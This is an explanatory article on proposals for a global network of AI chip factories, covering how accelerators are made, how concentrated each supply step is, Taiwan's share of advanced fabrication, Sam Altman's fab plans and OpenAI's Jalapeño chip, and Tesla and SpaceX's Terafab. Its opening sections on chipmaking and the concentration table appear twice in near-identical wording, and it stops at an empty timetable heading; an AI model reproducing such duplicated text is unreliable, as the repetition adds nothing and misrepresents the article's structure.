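# A global network of AI chip factories: the proposals and the arguments about compute supply

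## How is an AI chip made, and why in so few places?

A global network of AI chip factories would be a large set of new plants, in more countries than today, making the processors that run artificial intelligence. Some technology leaders have argued for one since late 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), planned dozens of plants, and Tesla and SpaceX are now building Terafab, the largest such project. Advocates argue that there is too little compute, the computing power available for training and running AI systems, and that the supply depends on too few places.

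Training is the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most compute-intensive part of AI development. Inference is the later use of the trained model, often in many copies at once, to answer questions or carry out tasks. Both run on AI accelerators, which are processors built or adapted for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia.

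### From design to data centre

An accelerator starts as a design. Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factory to make them. In 2025 it took 57 percent of the revenue of the world's ten largest chip-design companies, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce in *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government report. The government has an interest in showing how much the world needs Taiwan, but that matters more for the report's forecasts than for its revenue figures. Cadence, Synopsys and a subsidiary of Siemens dominate the market for the specialised software that Nvidia's engineers use. Some big buyers of accelerators also design their own. Google designs TPUs, which provide around three quarters of its compute, according to *Who owns the world's compute?* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware.

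The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on discs of silicon called wafers. Nvidia's main manufacturer is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). Most blank wafers come from a handful of firms, led by Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan and including GlobalWafers of Taiwan. In the fab, machines grow a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, and project part of the circuit onto it through a patterned mask. Etching removes the film that the pattern leaves exposed, and a beam of ions changes the conductivity of selected spots of silicon. The fab repeats this cycle layer by layer until the transistors are complete, then adds copper wiring to connect them. Finally, it tests the wafer electrically to find which chips work, and the share that do is called the yield.

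According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that a fab needs for the projection step when making chips at 5 nanometres (nm) and below. Manufacturers name their processes by these lengths, with smaller numbers for newer generations, although below about 14 nm the names have lost most of their connection to any real dimension. Japanese companies have a near-monopoly on the light-sensitive coatings for EUV, and three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are strong in the tools for deposition, etching and inspection. SMIC, China's largest foundry, has no EUV machines and must use an older kind of lithography, which lowers its yield and raises its costs.

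AI accelerators are now moving from TSMC's 4 nm process to its 3 nm process. Samsung, in South Korea, and Intel, in the United States, trail TSMC in making 3 nm chips for other companies. Most customers fix a chip's design one to three years before production, so a company that has planned for TSMC can't quickly move its order to another manufacturer, even one with spare capacity.

Large models need fast memory as well as a processor. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits next to the processor. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States, which makes much of its HBM in Taiwan. Advanced packaging joins the stacks to the processor. TSMC's technique, CoWoS, sets the chips side by side on a thin wafer that carries the connections between them, then mounts the whole on a substrate. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), an analysis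 for the research firm IDC, reports TSMC's monthly capacity targets as 165,000 wafers at 3 nm and 125,000 for CoWoS. CoWoS is one of the steps in short supply, and some customers who can't get it have turned to the packaging firms SPIL and Amkor, or to a rival technique from Intel.

After final tests, the accelerator goes into a server, often assembled by a Taiwanese manufacturer such as Foxconn or Wistron, and the server goes into a data centre. The biggest owners of these chips are the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

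### How concentrated is each step?

Economists have a standard number for this, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market, in percent:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + \dots$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares, so a monopoly scores $100^2 = 10{,}000$. A firm with 90 percent of the market contributes $90^2 = 8{,}100$, and its rivals can add at most 100 more, however they divide the remaining 10 percent. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so a market split equally among ten firms scores only 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. United States competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

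Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computed or collected the index for each layer of the AI industry. The column of equal-sized firms below is calculated from those values by division.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms | Where the shares come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 | Works of 2021 and 2022 on the chip industry |
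| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 | TrendForce estimate, 2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 | Counterpoint Research estimate, 2025 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 | Synergy Research Group estimate, 2025 |
| Use of frontier models | Top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 | Traffic on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 |

The market gets narrower as one moves from the finished AI service back towards the machines. Some rows are more reliable than others. The lithography sources are old, but *Taiwan at the Core* still lists ASML as the sole supplier in June 2026. The memory figure of 4,174 is the sum of the squared market shares of the three firms that hold the whole market (57, 22 and 21 percent), but those shares are an analyst's estimates, which change from quarter to quarter.

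I would put less weight on the packaging score as a measure of how hard it is for buyers to switch suppliers, because Akimitsu defines the market as CoWoS, which is TSMC's own technique. Including Intel's alternative would lower the score.

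## How is an AI chip made, and why in so few places?

A global network of AI chip factories would consist of many new plants making AI processors in more countries than today. Some technology leaders have argued for one since late 2023. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), planned dozens of plants, and Tesla and SpaceX now have the largest such project, Terafab, under construction. Advocates argue that there is too little compute, the computing power available for training and running AI systems, and that the supply depends on too few places.

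Training is the stage in which an AI model learns from vast amounts of data. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the most compute-intensive part of AI development. Inference is the later use of the trained model, often in many copies at once, to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training and inference both run on AI accelerators, which are processors designed or adapted for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia.

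### From design to data centre

An accelerator starts as a design. Nvidia designs its chips but owns no factory to make them. In 2025 it earned 57 percent of the combined revenue of the world's ten largest chip-design companies, according to TrendForce figures cited in *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government report. The government has an interest in showing how much the world needs Taiwan, though this matters more for the report's forecasts than for its revenue figures. Cadence, Synopsys and a subsidiary of Siemens dominate the market for the specialised software that chip designers use. Some big buyers of accelerators also design their own, such as Google with its TPU. *Who owns the world’s compute?*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that TPUs provide around three quarters of Google's compute.

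The design then goes to a fab, a factory that makes chips on thin discs of silicon called wafers. Nvidia's main manufacturer is the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). A few firms make most of the blank wafers, led by Shin-Etsu and Sumco of Japan and including GlobalWafers of Taiwan. In the fab, machines grow a thin film on the wafer, coat it with a light-sensitive chemical, and project part of the circuit onto it through a patterned mask. Etching removes the film that the pattern leaves unprotected, and a beam of ions changes the conductivity of selected areas of the silicon. The fab repeats this cycle layer by layer until the transistors are complete, then adds the copper wiring that connects them. Finally, it tests the wafer electrically to find which chips work; the share that do is called the yield.

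According to the OECD's *The chip landscape*, a fab needs extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography for the projection step to make chips at 5 nanometres (nm) and below, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines. Manufacturers name their processes by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, although below about 14 nm the names have lost most of their connection to any real dimension. Japanese companies have a near-monopoly on the light-sensitive coatings for EUV, and three American firms (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) are strong in the tools for deposition, etching and process control. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer for outside customers, has no access to EUV machines and must use an older kind of lithography, which lowers its yield and raises its costs.

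AI accelerators are now moving from 4 nm processes to 3 nm. Samsung, in South Korea, and Intel, in the United States, trail TSMC in making 3 nm chips for other companies. Most customers fix a chip's design one to three years ahead, so a designer who has planned for TSMC can't quickly move the order to another manufacturer, even if it has spare capacity.

A processor is of little use to a large model without fast memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips that sits right next to the processor. Only three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States, which has a core production base in Taiwan. Advanced packaging joins the stacks to the processor. TSMC's technique, CoWoS, sets the chips side by side on a thin layer that carries the connections between them, then mounts the whole assembly on a substrate. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026),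 an analysis for the research firm IDC, reports TSMC's monthly capacity targets as 165,000 wafers at 3 nm and 125,000 for CoWoS. CoWoS is one of the steps in short supply, and some customers who can't get it have turned to the packaging firms SPIL and Amkor or to a rival technique from Intel.

After final tests, the accelerator goes into a server. A Taiwanese manufacturer such as Foxconn or Wistron may well have assembled the server, which then goes into a data centre. The biggest owners of AI chips are the American companies Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle.

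### How concentrated is each step?

Economists have a standard number for this, the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms in a market, in percent:

$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + s_3^2 + \dots$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) measures market concentration by adding the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly has an HHI of $100^2 = 10{,}000$. A firm with 90 percent of the market contributes $90^2 = 8{,}100$, and its rivals together add at most 100. A market split equally among ten firms has an HHI of 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the HHI gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. United States competition agencies call a market highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800.

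Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared the layers of the AI industry on this scale. The column of equal-sized firms below is calculated from those values by division.

| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equal-sized firms | Where the shares come from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 | 1.0 | Works of 2021 and 2022 on the chip industry |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 | TrendForce estimate, 2025 |
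| High-bandwidth memory | Top firm, about 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 | Counterpoint Research estimate, 2025 |
| Cloud infrastructure | Top three, 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 | Synergy Research Group estimate, 2025 |
| Use of frontier models | Top firm, 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 | Traffic on OpenRouter, 20 July 2026 |

The market becomes more concentrated from the finished AI service back to the chipmaking machines, which Sastry and colleagues say helps oversight. The table's lithography sources are old, but ASML was still the sole supplier in June 2026, according to *Taiwan at the Core*. The memory score is easy to check, since three firms hold the whole market and their shares of 57, 22 and 21 percent give exactly 4,174. But those shares are an analyst's estimate, and such estimates change from quarter to quarter.

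The packaging score may overstate how stuck buyers are, because Akimitsu counts only CoWoS, TSMC's own technique, as the market. Including Intel's alternative would probably lower the score. The cloud row uses revenue as a stand-in for computing capacity. The last row is the weakest, because it relies on OpenRouter, a single service that routes requests to many models, and people who use ChatGPT or Gemini directly don't pass through it. The market for models could easily be more concentrated than the score of 1,150 suggests.

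### How much of the leading edge is in Taiwan?

Akimitsu also lists Taiwan as having 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication (logic chips are processors, not memory). The table is dated 2025, but its source for this figure is from 2021. The figure appears in a 2021 study by the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body, and the Boston Consulting Group. The study placed all manufacturing capacity below 10 nm in Taiwan and South Korea, the technology news site Tom's Hardware reported at the time.

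Later counts give Taiwan a smaller share. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* puts the 2022 split below 10 nm at 69 percent to 31. A drop of 23 points in so short a time is probably due as much to differences in how analysts counted as to new fabs. TrendForce's *Foundry Capacity Market Share of Advanced Process to Decline in Taiwan, Korea* (2024) gives Taiwan 66 percent for 2024, but its much looser definition of "advanced" includes processes as old as 16 nm. The last two rows of the next table are forecasts, one from TrendForce and one from ITRI, a Taiwanese research institute.

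| Year | Processes counted | Taiwan | South Korea | United States | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 study | Below 10 nm | 92% | 8% | 0% | Tom's Hardware |
| 2022 | Below 10 nm | 69% | 31% | 0% | Tom's Hardware |
| 2024 | 16/14 nm and below | 66% | 11% | 10% | TrendForce |
| 2029 (forecast) | 2 to 6 nm | 61% | 11% | 16% | *Taiwan at the Core* |
| 2030 (forecast) | 16 nm and below | 56% | 7% | 24% | *Taiwan at the Core* |

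The 2024 figure can be roughly checked against more recent data. TrendForce expected TSMC to hold 69 percent of the three big manufacturers' advanced capacity in the last quarter of 2025, with Samsung holding 21 percent and Intel 10 percent. More than 90 percent of TSMC's capacity was in Taiwan at that time. Multiplying the two shares puts at least 62 percent of the three firms' advanced capacity in Taiwan, counting only TSMC's plants.

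About two thirds is therefore a fair estimate of Taiwan's share of advanced chips, broadly defined. Its share of AI accelerators is probably well above that, because the newest ones depend on TSMC's 3 nm lines and TSMC makes an even larger share of its advanced chips in Taiwan than of its chips overall. The figure may be close to 92 percent, but the old study is not evidence for that.

Differences of a few percentage points between these sources mean little. Semiconductor Digest reported TrendForce's American share as 12 percent for 2023, and the share for 2024 is 10 percent, although the United States was adding fabs at the time. The OECD counted 1.55 million wafers a month of logic capacity below 20 nm in Taiwan in September 2025 and 0.84 million in the United States (both in 8-inch equivalents), which makes the United States look far stronger than the table does. Intel's plants for its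 own processors presumably explain much of that difference. The OECD also warns that the commercial databases disagree about what individual fabs make and tend to overstate capacity at the smallest sizes.

The forecasts are the least reliable figures. ITRI assumes that companies will finish every announced fab on schedule, but Intel and Samsung have already moved some of their dates. SIA's *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2024) is more optimistic about the United States. It forecasts that the US share of capacity below 10 nm will rise from zero in 2022 to 28 percent by 2032.

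### Why the industry concentrated

AI chips are made in so few places partly because making them is expensive. TSMC spent $40.9 billion on plant and equipment in 2025. UMC, Taiwan's second-largest contract chipmaker, spent $1.8 billion, and the American firm GlobalFoundries spent $0.7 billion. Neither UMC nor GlobalFoundries competes at the leading edge. They chose not to invest in it, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023), which listed TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only companies able to make logic chips below 10 nm at commercial scale.

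Most of a fab's costs stay the same however many wafers it makes. At half capacity, the fixed cost per wafer is about twice what it would be at full capacity, so a company needs enough orders to fill a fab before building one. Larger fabs also spread these costs over more wafers. The average advanced logic fab in the OECD data has a capacity of 72,000 wafers a month, compared with 47,000 for fabs that make older kinds of logic.

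Manufacturers also have to raise yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work. A new process starts with many defects, and engineers find the causes by running wafers and studying the failures. TrendForce relayed an unconfirmed press report that the yield of Intel's newest process, 18A, had risen from 65 to 85 percent. If that report is right, a wafer that holds 100 chips now gives 85 working ones instead of 65 for about the same cost, so each working chip costs roughly a quarter less. A manufacturer with more customers runs more wafers and has more failures to learn from, and its lower costs then bring in more customers.

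TSMC's business model reinforces this loop. Before 1987, companies that designed chips usually made them too, and each had to keep its own fabs busy. Morris Chang founded TSMC that year as a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs and sells none of its own. A designer can give its plans to a foundry without helping a competitor, and the foundry can fill its fabs with orders from many designers. In 2024 TSMC made 11,878 products for 522 customers. This arrangement let Nvidia grow so large without building a fab, and it is also why so many fierce competitors share one manufacturer.

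TSMC's share of world foundry revenue rose from 55.4 percent in 2022 to 72.3 percent in the first quarter of 2026. (By Zeng's wider measure, which also counts chipmakers that produce their own designs, its share will be 44 percent in 2026.) This dominance is not inevitable. Intel and Samsung both had 2 nm devices on the market in the first quarter of 2026, before TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those devices were a PC processor and a phone chip, and releasing a product first doesn't show that a company can make it in volume at a high yield for outside customers.

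None of this requires the fabs to be in Taiwan. The Stimson Center, an American think tank, argues that they stay there because of the nearby suppliers and the deep pool of skilled workers. TSMC develops each new process in Taiwan, with nearly 7,000 research staff, and makes its pilot runs there before volume production. Suppliers of chemicals, parts and packaging are close by when something goes wrong. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, TSMC tried an American plant as early as 1996, through the WaferTech joint venture in Washington state with three of its clients, and its leaders knew beforehand that costs would be higher than in Taiwan.

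### What "diversifying" can mean

People who want to diversify the supply of AI chips may be concerned with location (having fabs in more places), ownership (having more companies or governments own and run leading-edge fabs), or access (who gets the chips). Progress on one of these need not bring progress on the others. For example, TSMC's site in Arizona adds a location, but TSMC still owns it.

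TSMC has committed $165 billion to its Arizona site, for six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre. The first fab has made 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024. TrendForce reports that 3 nm production could follow as early as 2027 and that the Arizona business turned a profit in 2025. The site has spread wafer fabrication geographically, though in June 2026 TSMC was still seeking permits for its first packaging plant there. It has not broadened ownership of the fabs or access to the chips. TSMC already dominated the market, and the Arizona fab's main customers include Apple and Nvidia, which already bought from it. Most of the world's AI chips still go to a few buyers. By the end of 2025 Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63 percent in early 2024, before the Arizona fab began volume production.

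## Who has proposed a network of AI chip factories, and what became of the plans?

Sam Altman's plan of 2023 and 2024 best fits the term "global network". It called for dozens of plants in several countries, selling to more than one buyer. Nobody has built any of them. OpenAI has since designed its own chip, which TSMC makes. Terafab, a single complex in Texas, has progressed furthest. Its owners, Tesla and SpaceX, want the chips mainly for themselves.

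Most newspaper reporting on Altman's plan relied on anonymous sources, and OpenAI disputes the largest figure. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has announced much of Terafab himself, often on calls with investors, but it is unclear how much of it he will build, or when.

### Altman's fundraising

Altman was already working on a chip venture when he briefly lost his job as head of OpenAI in November 2023, and he resumed it when he returned. On 20 January 2024, Ludlow, Bass and colleagues (2024) reported for Bloomberg, in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips*, that he was seeking money for a global network of fabs, with top chip manufacturers as partners. Their sources, all anonymous, named G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, and SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, as possible investors. The talks with G42 alone had concerned $8 billion to $10 billion. Two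 people said that Microsoft, then OpenAI's largest investor, was interested. OpenAI, G42, Microsoft, SoftBank, Intel and TSMC all declined to comment.

Nover wrote in *Sam Altman’s chip ambitions* that the venture was code-named Tigris and that Altman wanted OpenAI to make the chips itself. Later reporting contradicts the second claim.

Altman had often said in public that OpenAI couldn't get enough chips. People familiar with his thinking told Ludlow and colleagues that he expected a chip shortage to limit how widely AI could spread. A network of fabs takes years to build, so he thought the industry had to start immediately to have enough supply near the end of the decade.

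In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman was seeking $5 trillion to $7 trillion to build AI chip infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion* and The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman aims to build trillion-dollar AI chip infrastructure* both relayed the plan. Investors, many of them from the Middle East, would provide the money, perhaps partly as loans. Existing foundries, chiefly TSMC, would build and run the fabs, and power companies would run the power plants to supply them. OpenAI would commit to buying a large quantity of the chips, and other companies could buy the rest.

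Foundries want enough orders to fill a fab before they build it. Under this structure, OpenAI would have brought the orders and the investors would have paid for construction. But the orders depended on OpenAI's ability to pay. OpenAI took in about $3 billion a year in 2024 and spent about $7 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC execs allegedly dismissed Sam Altman as ‘podcasting bro’*. A leading-edge fab cost $20 billion to $30 billion at the time.

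The sum was enormous by the industry's standards. Worldwide chip sales came to $527 billion in 2023, and forecasts put spending on fab equipment at about $97 billion for 2024. At those rates, $5 trillion to $7 trillion equaled 9 to 13 years of chip sales, or 50 to 70 years of equipment spending. Spread over a decade, it would have come to $500 billion to $700 billion a year, about what the world was spending on chips.

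Altman's public statement was much more modest. He wrote on X that the world needs more AI infrastructure, including fab capacity, energy and data centres, than people are planning to build. He called this infrastructure and a resilient supply chain critical to economic competitiveness, and said that OpenAI would try to help. He confirmed his general aim in the post but didn't mention trillions of dollars or name any partner. The Decoder nevertheless read it as confirmation of the rumours. An OpenAI spokeswoman added that the company was having productive discussions about supply chains for chips, energy and data centres, would keep the US government informed, and would share details later.

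Altman has kept treating chips and power as one problem. In October 2025, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, he discussed energy as the binding constraint on building chips. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he agreed that electricity, fab capacity and consumer demand all have to be in place at the same time.

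### The 36 fabs

The figure of 36 fabs comes from a September 2024 New York Times report that cited nine anonymous sources. According to heise online's summary, *Sam Altman wanted 36 new chip factories from TSMC and others*, Altman had tried to persuade chipmakers including TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix to build 36 plants for AI accelerators, some of them in the Middle East. TSMC's managers found the idea absurd and too risky, and one source recalled them calling Altman a "podcasting bro". TSMC's chairman, C. C. Wei, had already said publicly at the company's 2024 shareholders' meeting that Altman was "too aggressive for me to believe". Wei's remark is the best evidence that TSMC was unwilling, since it doesn't depend on anyone's memory of a private meeting.

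An OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the company had never pursued investment plans in the trillions, and that, at most, the world might need that much over several decades.

The denial and the reports may conflict less than they seem to. At $20 billion to $30 billion each, 36 fabs would cost between $0.7 trillion and $1.1 trillion, or about 10 to 15 percent of $7 trillion. New fabs are getting more expensive, but each would have to cost nearly $200 billion to account for the whole sum. Most of the money must therefore have been for other things. Tom's Hardware describes the request to TSMC as covering both plants and data centres, and the earlier reports had included power plants. It's quite possible that Altman meant $7 trillion to cover everything AI would eventually need and that some listeners took it as the price of the fabs. The two sides do disagree about timing, however,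 since the New York Times' sources said he described an investment to be made over several years.

The United States government was another obstacle. Altman needed its support and met Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. According to the Wall Street Journal, officials worried about foreign control of a strategic supply and about giving Abu Dhabi too much power over AI. They had a specific reason to be cautious about G42. In January 2024 Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on China, had urged Raimondo to consider sanctions on the company because of its relationships with blacklisted Chinese firms, including Huawei.

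By September 2024 OpenAI was discussing a plan that would cost hundreds of billions of dollars and start with building in the United States. The manufacturers' refusal and the US government's objections each seem to have been enough to stop the original plan. Even with money from the Gulf, that plan needed a company able to run the fabs, and none had agreed to.

### OpenAI designs a chip and shops for supply

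OpenAI's next moves did not require it to build fabs. It worked with Broadcom, an American company that helps others design chips, under an agreement for accelerators that would together draw 10 gigawatts of electric power. In October 2025 it announced a letter of intent with Samsung to supply advanced chips for Stargate, OpenAI's programme of giant data centres in the United States.

In June 2026 OpenAI and Broadcom unveiled Jalapeño, an accelerator for inference. Semafor's *OpenAI pulls ahead on custom chips* (2026) presents it as part of a long-term strategy and says Altman saw early that computing infrastructure would matter as much as the models. A chip made for OpenAI's own models could lower the cost of serving them. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says its next-generation processors could be made at Samsung*, OpenAI's engineers defined the chip, Broadcom helped design it and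 TSMC made it, all in under 18 months.

Jalapeño gives OpenAI more control over what it buys but does not add to the world's capacity to make chips, because OpenAI still has to compete with Nvidia, Apple and others for space in TSMC's fabs. A second manufacturer would help, and for two days in September 2026 OpenAI appeared to have found one in Samsung. On 9 September Kim Kyung-hoon, head of OpenAI's Korean office, told a press conference that "joint production and research" on next-generation chips was among the areas where the two companies had made the most progress. News outlets concluded that Samsung would make OpenAI's processors.

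On 11 September the Korean office corrected this. The Korea Times' *'Nothing new to announce' on possible chip collaboration with Samsung* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that it had not announced any plans to develop chips through Samsung. OpenAI said the remark about closer collaboration referred to Samsung's adoption of ChatGPT and to the letter of intent from the previous October. This is an odd explanation of the words "joint production", but it is the company's official position. The statement leaves open whether the two companies are negotiating.

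Altman visited South Korea and Taiwan in autumn 2026. The Russian technology site iXBT collected reports of the trip in *Сэм Альтман провёл переговоры с Samsung, SK hynix и TSMC*. In South Korea he met representatives of Samsung and of SK Group, the parent of the memory maker SK Hynix. Richard Ho, who leads OpenAI's chip design, travelled with him. In Taiwan he met the chairman of the server manufacturer Foxconn. He reportedly also met Wei of TSMC and the server makers Quanta and Wistron. Korean newspapers speculated that Samsung might supply memory for Jalapeño and perhaps manufacture or package chips, but none reported a signed agreement. Reuters reported that OpenAI and Foxconn were working on a new area of cooperation.

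Altman had toured some of the same companies less than three years earlier, when he wanted them to build dozens of fabs funded by others. In 2026, as far as the press could tell, he was discussing memory, production slots and servers, as large customers ordinarily do. OpenAI planned to install the first Jalapeño chips before the end of 2026 and to grow to gigawatt scale later. A Taiwanese newspaper, citing suppliers, reported that TSMC makes Jalapeño on its 3 nm process and that OpenAI is considering A16, a newer TSMC process, for the second generation. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

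Altman still thinks the world needs more chip factories. On a podcast released on 29 October 2026, he said that self-replicating data centres were "within grasp". As Constantin (2026) summarises the argument in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will point its robots at building data centres*, AI would control robots, which would run chip factories, build turbines or solar panels, and put up data centres to provide the computing power for more AI. John Collison, the host, asked whether permits and parts were a bigger obstacle than labour. Altman replied that robots could make more of the parts too, and that this would end the shortage "over a long period of time".

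Collison also asked why high prices had not already brought more memory and chips onto the market. Altman answered that the invisible hand was failing, and that memory makers stay cautious because they remember almost going bankrupt after building too many factories. This was a more specific explanation than he gave in 2024. The robots are only an idea so far, and Altman gave no budget or date for a robot-run fab. His first plan failed because the companies with the necessary knowledge did not want to expand so fast, and robots would not solve that problem.

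### Terafab, from a remark to a site in Texas

At Tesla's shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said that even in the best case, suppliers would not make enough chips for Tesla's cars and robots, so it would probably have to build a "gigantic chip fab" itself. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says building his own 'TeraFab' chip fab* reports that Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, responded within days that advanced chip manufacturing is extremely hard, as much because of the engineering and science as the building.

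Musk expected to start at about 100,000 wafers a month and perhaps reach 1 million, about six times TSMC's capacity target for its 3 nm process.

In March 2026, Elon Musk announced Terafab as a joint project of Tesla and SpaceX. Jacobs (2026), in *Elon Musk outlines Tesla-SpaceX "Terafab" to build advanced chips in Austin*, describes an early plan that would begin with an "advanced technology fab" near Tesla's factory in Austin, able to make and test many kinds of chips. Musk had earlier named a 2 nm process as the target. He wanted enough chips each year for 100 to 200 gigawatts of computing on Earth, and eventually a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) for data centres in space. He gave no date for construction or production. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, thought the project might be "harder than sending rockets to Mars".

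The plan has since split between two sites. The research fab, where the companies intend to try out their process, stays in Austin, while the main complex goes to rural Grimes County. On 14 July 2026 two school districts there voted for tax agreements worth an estimated $1.66 billion to the project, according to Strategic Partnerships, a consultancy that follows public contracts. On 6 August the governor announced the site and a $30 million state grant (Office of the Texas Governor, *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County*, 2026). The first phase would create 3,000 jobs. The complex would make logic chips and memory and do advanced packaging under one roof.

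The press has often confused figures for the first phase with figures for the whole project. For example, the planned floor area of 100 million square feet is for the finished complex, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*. Cost figures need the same distinction. Musk gave his own cost estimate on a call in October 2026, according to UNN's *Musk announced the timeline for the release of Terafab chips* (2026).

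| Sum | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $16.8 billion | First phase | Office of the Texas Governor |
| $55 billion | Initial buildout in the planning documents | Strategic Partnerships |
| Up to $119 billion | All phases, of which there may be four | Strategic Partnerships, NTN24 |
| Tens of billions by early 2028, probably over $100 billion in the long term | Spending on equipment | Musk, in UNN |

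Morgan Stanley estimated that a leading-edge fab with a capacity of 100,000 wafers a month would cost up to $45 billion, while UBS estimated about $30 billion. If cost rises in proportion to capacity, the $16.8 billion for the first phase would pay for a capacity of between 37,000 and 56,000 wafers a month. The true number is probably lower, since some of the money has to go to memory and packaging. The first phase could still be a substantial plant, as TSMC calls a complex a "Megafab" if it can process between 30,000 and 100,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware. But its capacity would be far below the million wafers that Musk has talked about.

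### What the owners have committed to

SpaceX described Terafab much more cautiously when it prepared to go public. In its registration document, quoted by Electrek (2026), the company wrote that it had agreed only a "general framework" with Tesla. Each project would need separate agreements on timelines, milestones and spending, and neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay. Tom's Hardware reports that SpaceX also told investors that it expected to keep buying a significant portion of its computing hardware from other companies, and that Terafab might miss its goals or fail altogether.

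The missing contracts are more significant than the warning that Terafab might fail, because SpaceX was describing the actual state of its agreements. Companies that sell shares have a legal reason to list everything that could go wrong. In October 2026 Musk confirmed that SpaceX and Tesla still had not decided how to divide the cost. He was also considering merging the two companies, which would settle the question.

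The county agreement becomes a serious commitment for SpaceX only as the buildings go up. Cape Fear Advisors calculates from its terms, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, that the company could withdraw for $10 million while there is nothing on the site to tax. Once the campus is complete, SpaceX would have to repay three years of tax relief, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Intel, TSMC and the question of who runs the fab

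Neither Tesla nor SpaceX has made leading-edge chips. Intel joined the project in April 2026, and Terafab announced that it would use Intel's coming 14A process, a generation beyond the 2 nm that Musk first mentioned. The companies have not explained how the arrangement will work. Tom's Hardware's *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* reports a general understanding that Intel will license the process to Terafab, but it's unclear whether Intel's engineers will also help bring it into volume production. That help may be worth more than the licence, because a new process usually starts with a low yield.

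On 2 October 2026 the journalist Tim Culpan reported in his newsletter that Terafab was talking to TSMC. According to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration*, Culpan thought the most likely option was that TSMC would own and run the fab, and SpaceX would invest in it, promise to buy a certain volume of chips, or do both. He also described an option in which SpaceX would hold the majority and TSMC would supply the process and expertise. Musk confirmed the discussions the next day and added that "something may come of it", while TSMC did not comment.

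The more likely of Culpan's options is structured almost like Altman's 2024 plan, with a customer bringing money and orders and TSMC running the plant. Investors took the talks seriously, and Intel's shares fell more than 4 percent in early trading on the following Monday, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says TSMC could join Terafab*.

Two days later Musk ruled out any such arrangement. CNA's *Musk says TSMC won't run Terafab AI chip complex* reports that he was replying to a post that predicted TSMC would own and run the fab. He wrote that his companies would build and run it themselves and that TSMC could at most sublease part of it. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said the same day that Intel would stay in the project.

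A sublease seems unlikely. TSMC plans about ten new fab phases of its own, and a line set up for Intel's process would need different equipment and materials to run TSMC's. Intel would presumably also object to having a rival's engineers in the building. Musk may still need some agreement with TSMC, because Terafab lacks Intel's broad patent licence from TSMC and could infringe TSMC's patents even while using Intel's process.

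### The timetable

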